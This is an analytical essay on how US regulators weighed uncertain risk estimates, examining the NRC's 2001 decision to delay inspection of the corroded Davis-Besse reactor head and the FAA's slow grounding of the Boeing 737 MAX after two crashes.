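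### The hole in the head

The NRC's staff had been right about the danger they voted on. After the reactor shut down, inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it went about halfway through the wall.

Workers discovered the corrosion by chance. An NRC inspection report (2002) describes how a machine repairing nozzle 3 unexpectedly turned by 15 degrees on 5 March, and workers found the nozzle leaning against its neighbour. When they washed the boric acid off the head the next day, they saw a hole beside the nozzle, five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide. It went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, which the designers had never counted on to hold back the pressure. The lining was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick and had bulged upward by about an eighth of an inch.

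In 2004 the NRC estimated that the reactor could have run for another two to 13 months after 16 February before the head failed, though it warned that the figures were very uncertain. If the lower figure was right, the head would have lasted only two or three weeks past FirstEnergy's original shutdown date.

How much the extension added to the danger depends on how fast the hole grew. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, in which case most of the damage existed before the staff drafted the order. In February 2007 the NRC learned of a study that FirstEnergy had commissioned for a dispute with its insurer. The study concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, much of it might have appeared after 31 December 2001.

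The earlier warning signs fit the longer period better. According to GAO, radiation monitors in the containment building were collecting rust in 1999. Plant staff had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. A FirstEnergy official recalled showing an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, and said they would not have seemed significant at the time. Inspectors at the plant knew about the leaks and rust but did not recognise what they meant, so the information did not reach specialists who might have understood it.

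The reactor stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy installed a new head and replaced the plant's managers. The closure had cost the company about $640 million by the time the NRC approved a restart in March 2004.

### What FirstEnergy had told the NRC

In the autumn of 2001, FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough to justify waiting. In January 2006, the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements in that effort. A grand jury indicted two former employees and a contractor. According to the Justice Department, the indictment alleged that the three had falsely claimed that engineers had inspected areas they could not inspect and that the plant had completed boric acid procedures. It also alleged that the two former employees had supplied photographs with misleading captions.

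FirstEnergy paid $28 million, including about $4.3 million for community projects, to avoid prosecution. This came on top of a $5.45 million civil penalty from 2005, and each was the largest in the American nuclear industry at the time, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). Most of the earlier penalty was for running the reactor with a leak, and only $120,000 was for the false answers to the bulletin.

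The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) said that FirstEnergy's false answers had helped it run the reactor past 31 December, and that the agency would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the leak. This is only partly convincing, because by November 2001 the staff had rejected the company's photographs as too poor to rely on and thought the nozzles were probably cracked and leaking. The deception probably mattered more because it hid the large deposits of boric acid left on the head in 2000. If the staff had known about those, somebody might have suspected corrosion.

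### The inspector general against the commissioners

The inspector general, Hubert Bell, had opened an inquiry after a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists, and reached five findings. Nine days after Bell's report, the NRC's chairman replied for all five commissioners (Meserve, 2003, in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*). They accepted part of one finding and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

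| Inspector general's finding | Commissioners' reply |
|---|---|
| The delay came "in large part" from a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and defeated the bulletin's purpose. | Wrong. The NRC considers cost only once safety is assured, and the staff had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. |
| The 31 December date had no scientific basis, and the staff got caught up in defending it although Collins had said that safety could not be assured without an inspection. | Misleading. The date was never rigid, because the bulletin let licensees justify a later one. Only the timing of the inspection was in dispute. |
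| The NRC appeared to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. | Wrong. An order based on a lack of reasonable assurance does not need absolute proof. |
| Collins claimed never to have intended to issue the order, for lack of a regulatory basis, although the draft set out a strong one and every office had approved it. | No senior official remembers Collins raising such doubts. The NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. |
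| The staff documented the case for the order well, but did not document their reasons for dropping it or fully understand the compensatory measures. | Partly right. The staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the measures, but the confusion did not affect their risk assessment. |

The bulletin did allow a later inspection, as the commissioners said, but only if the licensee justified it. The draft order of 21 November stated that FirstEnergy had not done so. Their defence therefore depends on what the staff learned in the following week. The commissioners also relied heavily on the unanimous vote, without mentioning that three of the same people had just voted to issue the order.

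They also complained that readers would blame the staff for corrosion that nobody involved in the decision knew about, and called this "Monday-morning quarterbacking". That is a fair objection to judging the decision by the hole, and Bell's inquiry had deliberately left the cause of the hole to other investigators. An NRC official told Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that the agency would have closed the plant at once had it known. Still, the hole counts in favour of the reasoning in the draft order. Collins had argued that nobody could be confident about the head without inspecting it, and an inspection could reveal a hazard that nobody had thought of, which the staff's vote could not account for.

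The reply about Collins also creates a problem for the commissioners' side, because if the legal basis for an order was as clear as they said, legal doubts cannot explain why the NRC did not issue one. Collins told the inspector general that the draft was meant to put the commissioners on notice while talks with the company continued. By that account, the draft was partly a bargaining tool, and it moved FirstEnergy's shutdown date by six weeks.

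One document supports the commissioners on the compensatory measures. The risk estimate that staff showed to the commissioners' assistants on 30 November was labelled as excluding the measures, so the misunderstanding about the operator would not have changed it. But if the estimate excluded the measures, it does not show that they made the reactor safe enough to run, which was the reason staff had given Bell for the decision.

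Little other evidence survives to settle the matter. The staff kept no list of who attended the private meeting, no record of the votes and no analysis of what the measures were worth. The NRC sent FirstEnergy its written reasons in December 2002, a year after promising them, and called the delay an "oversight".

### Whether money caused the delay

Bell repeated the finding about money in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the U.S. Congress* for the six months to March 2003. GAO later found no evidence in the NRC's records "to support or refute" the finding. GAO also could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because NRC staff had documented so little of it. The NRC still had no specific guidance on when to close a plant, a gap that GAO had reported in 1987.

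NRC officials discussed FirstEnergy's costs. According to an internal memo of 21 November, the company's president had told Collins that closing before February would have a significant impact. A senior official told Bell that the staff had considered how much a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, particularly if an inspection found no cracks. Collins defended this in principle, saying that if safety could be maintained at a lower cost, "we should take that business case into consideration". By then, reducing unnecessary burdens on licensees was one of the NRC's official goals. Utilities had once passed the cost of a shutdown on to customers, but because of deregulation shareholders now bore more of it.

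Some of the most quoted evidence, however, concerns the NRC's earlier choice of 31 December over an immediate shutdown. On 15 November an NRC manager wrote that the agency was using its discretion to let the plants run until 31 December, "but not beyond". The next day another manager wrote that the NRC could justify closing them that day, but that "it would clearly be punitive" to do so when they might wait a month for inspection equipment. These emails show that concern for licensees' costs helped the NRC decide against an immediate shutdown, but not why it later allowed Davis-Besse another 47 days. The equipment shortage is also a weak safety argument for waiting, because a reactor that is shut down cannot eject a nozzle.

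Fear of a legal fight is another possible explanation. One senior official told Bell that litigation was so burdensome that the NRC tried to make sure it would win before it acted. But FirstEnergy, though it argued hard for a later date, was not threatening to defy the agency. Shortly before the draft went to the commissioners, its president told Collins that the company would close the reactor voluntarily by 31 December if the staff remained unconvinced. The president said a telephone call would have been enough, and Collins confirmed that the company had offered to close without an order.

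Under the D.C. Circuit's 1987 ruling, the NRC could consider cost only if adequate protection was already assured. On 16 November Collins wrote that it could not be assured without an inspection, but by 29 November had decided that it could. In between, FirstEnergy had supplied a new risk analysis, an earlier shutdown date and some measures of doubtful value, but no new inspection of the reactor head. Such a shift towards the licensee's position on so little new evidence is what one would expect if officials were yielding to economic pressure.

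This does not prove that FirstEnergy's costs influenced the staff, who also had reassuring results from other reactors and a deadline they could not defend. Nothing in the records suggests that they thought an accident was likely and let the reactor run anyway to save the company money. It is more plausible that sympathy for the company's costs made them readier to accept a weak case for waiting. Testing that would require knowing how effective they thought the compensatory measures were before they agreed to the February date, and they wrote no such assessment.

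## The Davis-Besse risk estimate and the proof the regulator asked for

The NRC staff who let Davis-Besse run until 16 February 2002 estimated that the seven extra weeks added about a one in 200,000 chance of core damage. Some of the officials who accepted the February date told GAO they had relied largely on this estimate, while another had disregarded it. The estimate was lower than the staff's own inputs implied, but still higher than the guidance they were using allowed.

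### How the staff calculated the risk

The staff first estimated how often a nozzle at the plant would break off and leave a hole in the reactor head. They settled on 2×10⁻² a year, or one chance in 50. They then needed the chance that the emergency systems would fail to keep the fuel covered after such a break. FirstEnergy supplied a figure of 2.7×10⁻³, about one in 370. Multiplying the two gives the increase in core damage frequency:

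2×10⁻² × 2.7×10⁻³ = 5.4×10⁻⁵ a year, or about one in 18,500

Baseline estimates for the plant ran from 4×10⁻⁵ to 6.6×10⁻⁵ a year, so the cracked nozzles roughly doubled its risk.

The extra operation lasted 47 days, or 0.13 of a year. Prorating the risk gives 5.4×10⁻⁵ × 0.13 = 7.0×10⁻⁶, or about one in 140,000. The NRC's written assessment of December 2002 gave 5×10⁻⁶. According to GAO's footnotes, the staff treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4×10⁻⁶, and then lowered that to 5.0×10⁻⁶ "to account for uncertainties". That reduction is hard to justify, because uncertainty calls for a range rather than a lower estimate.

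An earlier, larger adjustment had produced the one-in-50 figure. FirstEnergy based its estimate on 16 leaking nozzles at five similar reactors over an assumed 15 reactor-years, or about 1.1 leaks per reactor per year. It assumed that its inspections would miss a leak only 5% of the time, and calculated 2.58×10⁻³ ejections a year. NRC staff gave the company little or no credit for its inspections (their accounts differ on whether they counted the one in 1996) and got 3.4×10⁻², about 13 times as much. An NRC analyst, Jin Chung, then cut this to 2×10⁻² to "reflect best estimate rather than 75 percentile fracture mechanics", which apparently meant assuming typical crack growth instead of fairly fast growth. In 2004, the agency could not explain the cut more fully. Without it, the increase in core damage frequency would have been 9.2×10⁻⁵ a year.

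GAO had hired three engineering professors, John Lee, Thomas Pigford and Gary Was, to review the calculation. The people they interviewed gave different sources for the ejection figure: a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, FirstEnergy and outside contractors. The Argonne scientist's results did not match the figure.

### Comparing it with the NRC's thresholds

The staff used Regulatory Guide 1.174 to judge the risk, which the NRC wrote for licensees asking to change their licences. One official also cited a companion guide on relaxing a plant's operating rules, such as limits on how long safety equipment may be out of service.

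| Measure | NRC guideline | Staff estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in core damage frequency | Below 10⁻⁶ a year: generally approve. From 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵: consider after further analysis. Above 10⁻⁵: generally refuse. | 5.4×10⁻⁵ a year |
| Added probability of core damage while a rule is relaxed | Up to 5×10⁻⁷ | 5×10⁻⁶, or 7×10⁻⁶ by simple proration |

The estimate was more than five times the level at which the NRC would generally refuse a licence change and at least ten times the limit for relaxing a rule.

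NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that the agency had at times allowed much higher risks at other plants. In comments on GAO's draft, they called 5.4×10⁻⁵ an intermediate step that assumed a full year of operation at the higher risk, which nobody had proposed. They argued that the plant would run at the higher risk for seven weeks, or 13% of the year, and at no added risk for the rest, so the average increase was about 5×10⁻⁶ a year, in the guide's middle band.

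GAO's consultants compared this averaging to a motorist who drives at 100 miles per hour for a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage otherwise, and claims an average speed of 10 miles per hour. Averaging over ten years would make almost any risk look negligible. GAO found no evidence that anyone at the NRC had made the calculation before February 2004, by which time the consultants had challenged the estimate.

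The NRC was right that a hazard has a lower expected harm over seven weeks than over a year. The natural way to account for this is to compare the probability over the seven weeks with a limit on probability, but the 5×10⁻⁷ limit was also a poor fit. The NRC said it was meant for very high risks lasting about five hours, and GAO accepted that it was not directly relevant. The NRC had no threshold for a hazard lasting several weeks. Even the averaged figure fell in the band that called for further analysis, and NRC staff did not document why they found the risk acceptable.

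Officials disagreed on whether the main guide applied. The draft shutdown order relied on it. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, said in February 2003 that the guide covered permanent changes and, read literally, did not apply to six more weeks of operation, according to *Commission Comments On The Abandonment Of The Agency's Risk-Informed Safety Decision Making* (2003), a letter from the watchdog group Nuclear Information and Resource Service. Yet the December 2002 assessment had cited the guide to show that the risk was acceptable, and the NRC did so again in 2004.

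### What the model left out

The consultants' most serious criticism was that the model left out corrosion. The staff assumed that leaking water would leave only harmless dry crystals. But water escaping through a cracked nozzle had to travel six to eight inches to reach the surface, which gave its acid time to concentrate. The model also left out cracks running along a nozzle, because these seldom make the nozzle break off. The consultants believed that leaks from such cracks had caused most of the damage to the head.

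The NRC had some of this information. A 1994 internal memo concluded that a leaking crack could corrode the head, but that the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten its strength. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, had published corrosion tests in 1998. An NRC official said the agency had not considered them because the institute had not "submitted" the report. The institute pointed out that the NRC charged for submissions.

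In its defence, the NRC said that all six similar reactors had shown only small dry deposits and no corrosion, and that it had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the Davis-Besse head. These points make the omission easier to excuse, but they also show how much the estimate depended on the condition of a part that nobody had fully inspected.

The staff never carried out an uncertainty analysis either. They told the consultants that the result was accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3", but gave no basis for this. If they were right, the increase in core damage frequency was between 1.8×10⁻⁵ and 1.6×10⁻⁴ a year, and the whole range was above the refusal level. A slide that staff showed to the commissioners' assistants on 30 November 2001, which NIRS quoted in testimony to the commissioners, gave a wider range, from 1.1×10⁻⁶ to 1.3×10⁻⁴ a year. The low end was close to the level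 that the NRC generally approves, and the high end was 13 times the refusal level. In a status report of the same day, also quoted in the testimony, staff conceded that the increase could exceed the normally accepted guidelines, but judged that the consequences would not pose an undue risk to the public.

The consultants thought that a realistic margin of error would have made the estimate nearly worthless. They also concluded that a proper analysis would have given "clear guidance for prompt shutdown". These conclusions are consistent only if a proper analysis would have included corrosion, and the need to include it is easier to recognize after the hole has been found.

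The guidance gave officials little help with such an uncertain number. It listed five safety principles but didn't say how to weigh them or what to do if a plant failed some. Brian Sheron, the manager who called the decisive meeting, told the consultants that the risk figure was a "calibration point" that mattered little unless it was wildly extreme. A senior official called Davis-Besse a learning tool because it was really the first time the agency had used this method to make an operating decision.

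### The NRC's later estimate

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that the plant's faults had together raised the probability of core damage by 6×10⁻³, or six chances in 1,000. The analysis covered the year before workers found the hole, according to an NRC note announcing the preliminary version (2004). The estimate was about 110 times the November 2001 figure of 5.4×10⁻⁵ for a full year.

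The two figures measure different things. The later one combined the damaged head with design problems in the high-pressure pumps and a drain that debris could have clogged, which would have stopped the plant from reusing its cooling water. The staff did not know about most of this in 2001. But both numbers they multiplied were too optimistic, because the head could fail in a way they had not considered and the emergency systems were less reliable than they assumed.

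The low estimate also made a shutdown look too expensive for the risk it would avoid. Davis-Besse spent about $23 million on replacement power during a 42-day outage in 2000, so 47 days would have cost roughly $26 million. If the chance of an accident was one in 140,000, spending that much to avoid it would make sense only if the accident would do about $3.7 trillion of harm. With the later estimate, prorated over 47 days, the break-even figure is about $33 billion. The NRC could not lawfully use this comparison to decide what adequate protection required, and the consultants found that nobody had presented one. Still, an official who believed the 2001 estimate and knew what an outage cost could easily have thought a shutdown order excessive.

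### Steven Long's dissent

Steven Long, a senior risk analyst at the NRC, was one of the three people who voted to issue the order. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, a memo to the commissioners, Long (2003) objected to how others had described that meeting. Managers had outnumbered technical reviewers, and the managers had voted against the order while the reviewers voted for it. Long had agreed that a nozzle ejection before 16 February was unlikely, but he had not agreed that there was no significant safety concern.

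Long's first argument concerned the 150 days between the NRC's bulletin of 3 August and the 31 December deadline. The cracks had been a danger throughout that period as well. Applying the staff's estimate to it, and assuming a constant risk, gives:

5.4×10⁻⁵ × 150/365 = 2.2×10⁻⁵

That is more than twice the refusal level, even with the averaging the NRC later defended. The method would not have justified waiting until 31 December, so it could not sensibly justify waiting 47 days longer.

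A limit on added risk has to cover the whole period of waiting, or a regulator can meet it indefinitely by approving a few weeks at a time. A defender of the decision could argue that the risk before 31 December was already in the past, and that the regulator could still decide only about the next 47 days. But the defender could have made the same argument on 16 February, and again after every later extension.

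Long's second argument concerned how much danger the NRC would tolerate before it considered protection inadequate. The agency had no official number, but it accepted some plants with core damage frequencies well above 10⁻⁴ a year, so Long inferred that any limit must be higher than that. If two of the 69 reactors of this type ejected a nozzle every year, the average increase in core damage frequency would be:

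2/69 × 2.7×10⁻³ = 7.8×10⁻⁵ a year

With two ejections a year, the average is still below 10⁻⁴. A third would bring it to 1.2×10⁻⁴. By this standard, the NRC could have expected two reactors a year to have a hole blown in the vessel head and still have called the fleet adequately safe. Its regulations require an "extremely low probability" of a gross rupture in the reactor's pressure boundary, the metal that holds in the cooling water. In its December 2002 letter to FirstEnergy, the agency said that strict conformance with this requirement was unnecessary. Long objected that the NRC had relaxed a regulation without public comment.

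The model assumes that emergency systems will prevent core damage in 369 out of 370 nozzle ejections, so even a reactor certain to eject a nozzle within the year would have an added core damage frequency of only about 3×10⁻³ per year. Long doubted that even this would clearly justify a shutdown order, because nobody had defined adequate protection numerically. Requiring the pressure boundary to stay intact avoids this problem because the requirement does not depend on how well the emergency systems work.

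Long also thought the model too weak for this decision. Engineers in the United States had discovered cracks running around nozzles only that year, and they needed inspections to learn how common and how large the cracks were. The model therefore lacked inspection data, but the NRC was using it to argue that the inspection could wait. FirstEnergy's analysis had also excluded the four nozzles at the centre of the head, on the theory that they would not crack in the dangerous direction. Those four included the only nozzle later found to have such a crack and both nozzles that had corroded steel beside them.

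Long had spent 16 years promoting risk analysis within the agency and did not want it to abandon the method. The memo distinguished criticising the process from calling the decision wrong. Long worried most about a division director's statement to the commissioners that the process was "a good and appropriate model for future actions".

### A leak that only a shutdown could prove

Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, so a confirmed leak would have required a shutdown, and the NRC would not have needed a risk estimate. But nobody could confirm a leak while the reactor was running. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute. The licence allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, 40 times as much, and the plant's daily measurements were so imprecise that they were sometimes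 negative.

The NRC wanted irrefutable proof of a leak before it ordered a shutdown, but only a shutdown could provide it, which GAO called a Catch-22. The indirect evidence was strong. All six similar reactors had leaked, and FirstEnergy's own analyses implied between one and nine leaking nozzles at Davis-Besse. If leaks arose independently at a rate of 1.1 a year, the chance that none had started since the plant's last refuelling in the spring of 2000 was about one in six.

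The commissioners denied that the agency had required absolute proof. The draft order partly supports them, because it relied on a potentially hazardous condition and a lack of reasonable assurance, not on a proven leak. The agency told GAO that the lack of a legal basis was not why it had dropped the order, and GAO accepted this.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Samuel Collins, who headed the reactor office, told the inspector general that writing an order "without knowing with certainty that there were cracks" raised a legal issue. GAO's consultants reported that Sheron believed the NRC had no case under the licence's ban on leakage. According to Long, management presumed that the plant complied until someone identified an actual leak there.

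The denial is therefore accurate about the order the staff drafted, but not about how managers treated the ban on leakage. By insisting on certainty that the plant was violating the ban, managers gave up their simplest argument and had to show that the plant was too dangerous even if it was presumed to comply. For that they needed the risk estimate, which was unreliable because nobody had inspected the nozzles. The deadline was also arbitrary, and the consultants thought it had left NRC staff feeling that they had to prove their case, when the licensee should have had to justify waiting.

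Long argued that citing a plant for breaking its licence may well require an identified leak, but an order to inspect is a demand for information, and requiring that information as proof to justify the order would be "intractable circular logic". Long also argued that managers were inconsistent in rejecting statistics from other plants as evidence of a leak, because their risk estimate relied on data from other plants and from laboratories.

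### Shutdown guidance since 2002

In 2004 GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including how much weight to give each factor and how to judge the evidence. The NRC disagreed, saying that its existing rules were enough in the vast majority of cases and that its most senior managers could decide the rest. But by September 2005 it had released an office instruction, LIC-504, *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision Making Process for Emergent Issues* (2005).

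The fifth revision of the NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020) cites GAO's recommendations as its origin. Staff who learn of a new hazard must first ask whether the plant needs immediate action. They are to consider whether the plant has lost layers of protection or safety margin, and whether the hazard raises the core damage frequency by around 10⁻³ a year or more. The factors listed also include public confidence in nuclear power and the NRC's reputation, but not the licensee's costs. Staff have a month to record their reasons, and the process must not delay an urgent shutdown.

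The instruction would have prevented some of what went wrong in 2001. Staff must now document their assumptions and tell decision-makers how uncertain the estimates are. Where information is limited, they can do a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic values instead of best guesses. The instruction also warns managers about habits such as favouring the status quo and seeking evidence for what they already believe.

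The new instruction would not necessarily have closed Davis-Besse. The 2001 estimate of 5.4×10⁻⁵ was about 5% of the new 10⁻³ guideline, and even the top of the staff's range, 1.3×10⁻⁴, was well below it. Reaching 10⁻³ through nozzle failures alone would take more than one ejection every three years at a single reactor. An official could still have ordered a shutdown because the plant had probably lost a layer of protection, but the staff had recognised that in 2001 and still dropped the order. Under the instruction, the staff must still presume that a plant complying with the rules is adequately safe unless they can prove otherwise. The instruction also does not assign the weights that GAO wanted, because the NRC considered the inputs too different to combine by formula.

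More recent reforms give economic considerations more weight. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security, in addition to safety, in its licensing and related regulatory work. It also directs the agency to rewrite its regulations with the White House budget office, which reduces the NRC's independence in making rules. The order gives the White House no formal role in deciding whether to close a particular reactor. It also cannot repeal the Atomic Energy Act, on which the D.C. Circuit based its 1987 ban on considering cost in adequate protection decisions. But the Act sets no numerical limit for adequate protection, and an official whom the president has told to value nuclear output may be slower to conclude that a plant has fallen below the standard.

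## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: the United States grounds the aircraft after other countries

On 13 March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. The FAA can issue an emergency order on its Administrator's opinion alone, but most other major aviation regulators had grounded the aircraft first. The agency had known since November 2018 that a fault in the aircraft's software could cause a crash, and it had let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing prepared a fix.

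### How one faulty sensor could push the nose down

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS used a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle was too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight. Each push lasted up to 10 seconds. Pilots could reverse it with electric switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go, and this could repeat until they cut power to the stabiliser motor.

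This fault contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610 into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after it left Jakarta with 189 people on board. The pilots fought more than 20 MCAS activations, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff.

### A warning to pilots

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which airlines must follow. The agency warned that one falsely high sensor reading could set off repeated nose-down commands and that the aircraft might hit the ground. It told pilots to use the procedure they already knew for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without their command. It also listed nine possible signs of the fault, including a shaking control column and disagreement between the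 airspeed displays.

Neither document mentioned MCAS. FAA engineers had named it in a draft of the directive, but the agency removed the reference. Stephen Dickson, who became Administrator later in 2019, told the committee that a name missing from pilots' manuals could have confused them in an emergency, when they needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser, not troubleshoot software. The manuals omitted MCAS because Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to leave it out, and the FAA had agreed. Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the directive, after many of them had asked for information.

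Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Transportation Committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". An MCAS failure was slower to diagnose than an ordinary runaway stabiliser because its signs were different. The directive listed many signs, and pilots might face several at once. The FAA had not required any training. The committee cites a 2016 dissertation that found pilots take 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a sudden shock.

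### The estimate of 15 crashes

On 3 December 2018, the FAA estimated the remaining danger using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which predicts how many accidents a defect will cause. The directive came before this estimate because FAA staff begin by quickly judging whether a hazard needs urgent action. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes this process.

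The FAA assumed that 4,800 of the aircraft would eventually be in service, that the fleet would fly for 30 years, and that nobody would repair MCAS. It also assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation, even with the directive in force, and that each such failure would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft.

The result was 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, The Columbian reported. That is about 190 deaths per crash. Spread over 30 years, it gives:

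15.4 ÷ 30 = 0.51 crashes a year, or one about every 23 months

Any result above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue at least an airworthiness directive. The estimate was 770 times that level, but the FAA had already issued a directive, and the rule did not require it to ground the aircraft.

The yearly average also overstates the danger in the first few months, because most of the 4,800 aircraft had not yet been built. Airlines had about 240 at the time of the Lion Air crash and 387 by March 2019. At that rate of delivery, the fleet would have averaged about 400 aircraft between December 2018 and July 2019, when the FAA expected the repair. Over those seven months, 400 aircraft would fly for a total of 233 aircraft-years. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 30 years, the FAA's estimate implies one crash per 9,350 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the repair was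 about 2.5%.

That figure depends heavily on the pilots. If one in 100 fails, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 false activations over the fleet's life, or one every 94 aircraft-years. The fleet could then expect about 2.5 of them before July. Changing only the share of pilots who fail gives very different answers:

| Pilots who fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
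|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 71% |

The estimated rate of false activations looks about right. If deliveries had been steady, the fleet had flown around 170 aircraft-years by the time of the Lion Air crash, and this estimate would predict about two activations in that time. At least two had occurred. The day before the crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had met the same fault and landed safely, so one of the two crews known to have faced it had crashed. The FAA could reply that neither crew had seen the directive, and two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they gave little support for a rate of one in 100.

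The same assumption made a grounding look very expensive relative to the risk it would avoid. At $10 million a death, roughly the value the Transportation Department was using, a 2.5% chance of 190 deaths is an expected loss of about $48 million. That is around $17,000 a month for each aircraft, a small fraction of the rent on a new airliner. If half the pilots fail, the expected loss is about $850,000 a month for each aircraft, and a grounding looks much more reasonable.

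Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, gave The Columbian an example of how such a number can arise. For a different assessment, he asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would mishandle a particular failure, received "hugely varying estimates", and settled on one in 100. A National Academies panel that reviewed the method in 2022 found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in it, and the FAA refused to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel. The panel suggested the NRC's way of estimating risk as a model. Adopting it would have brought more data and a clearer account of uncertainty, but the NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse had also been far too low.

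### Why the FAA let the aircraft fly

FAA officials thought that pilots could handle the fault and that Boeing would soon remove it. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the House Transportation Committee that cockpit design assumes pilots will intervene, saying "Pilots are part of the system." Dickson wrote that by the time the FAA issued the directive, it had decided that the permanent fix was a design change. The directive was a temporary precaution, much like the compensatory measures at Davis-Besse.

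Boeing's timetable made the wait seem short. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the changes might take "six weeks-ish", or until early January. By the time of the second crash Boeing was aiming for 12 April, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The FAA had allowed until July, so it had not simply accepted Boeing's most optimistic date.

The committee accused the FAA of gambling with the public's safety. It thought the assumption about pilots much too generous, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012, compared with the roughly four seconds that FAA guidance assumes. The pilot judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test, which partly excuses the FAA's December estimate.

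The FAA's handling of the information it received afterwards is harder to excuse. On 17 December Boeing told the agency that it had analysed MCAS failures before making the system more powerful in 2016, and had not repeated the analysis. Boeing had also assumed that repeated false activations were no worse than one. FAA engineers did not examine MCAS in detail until January 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The agency was therefore relying on pilots to control a system its engineers did not yet fully understand.

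The FAA's draft review, dated 8 February, concluded that Boeing had broken no rules. That may have been correct, but it did not settle whether the aircraft was safe enough to fly. Like the NRC, the FAA's reviewers seem to have treated compliance as a sign of safety. On 1 March another FAA official warned Boeing that its plan to teach pilots about the revised MCAS through written material alone might not be enough. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, so more passengers were exposed to the fault as the repair was delayed.

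At a hearing in December 2019, Dickson gave a different defence, saying that after Lion Air the FAA "really didn't know what the root cause of the accident" was. But in later written answers to the House Transportation Committee, he confirmed that the agency had known that a bad sensor reading had made MCAS push the nose down, and that it had decided on a design change when it issued the directive. The Indonesian investigation would take another year, but the FAA already knew enough to estimate how many people the fault would kill.

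Nobody has established how far up the agency that estimate went. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered it on 11 December. Bahrami told the committee he was unfamiliar with the details, and the FAA declined to say who had known about it or to hand over its internal messages. On 14 February, Bahrami and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's chair as a "one-off", which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of another crash about every two years.

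### Four days in March

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed at 8:44 a.m. local time on Sunday 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died. The aircraft was another nearly new 737 MAX that had crashed shortly after take-off.

On Monday the FAA received preliminary flight data and began to study it. It also sent foreign regulators a notice in which it acknowledged reports of similarities with the Lion Air crash but said it had no data from which to draw conclusions or take action. In the same notice, it described the changes Boeing was making to the flight controls. China grounded its 737 MAXs that day.

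By Tuesday 12 March, the countries that had grounded the aircraft included Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia and Singapore, according to the House Transportation Committee. Airlines in Brazil, India, South Korea and elsewhere had also stopped flying it. At 6:10 that evening, Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting Administrator, announced that the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify a grounding.

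The foreign regulators grounded the aircraft until somebody could explain the crash, though they did not necessarily know more than the FAA. Elwell wanted evidence of a common cause before grounding it. Like the NRC managers who wanted proof of a leak at Davis-Besse, he was asking for more than the law required.

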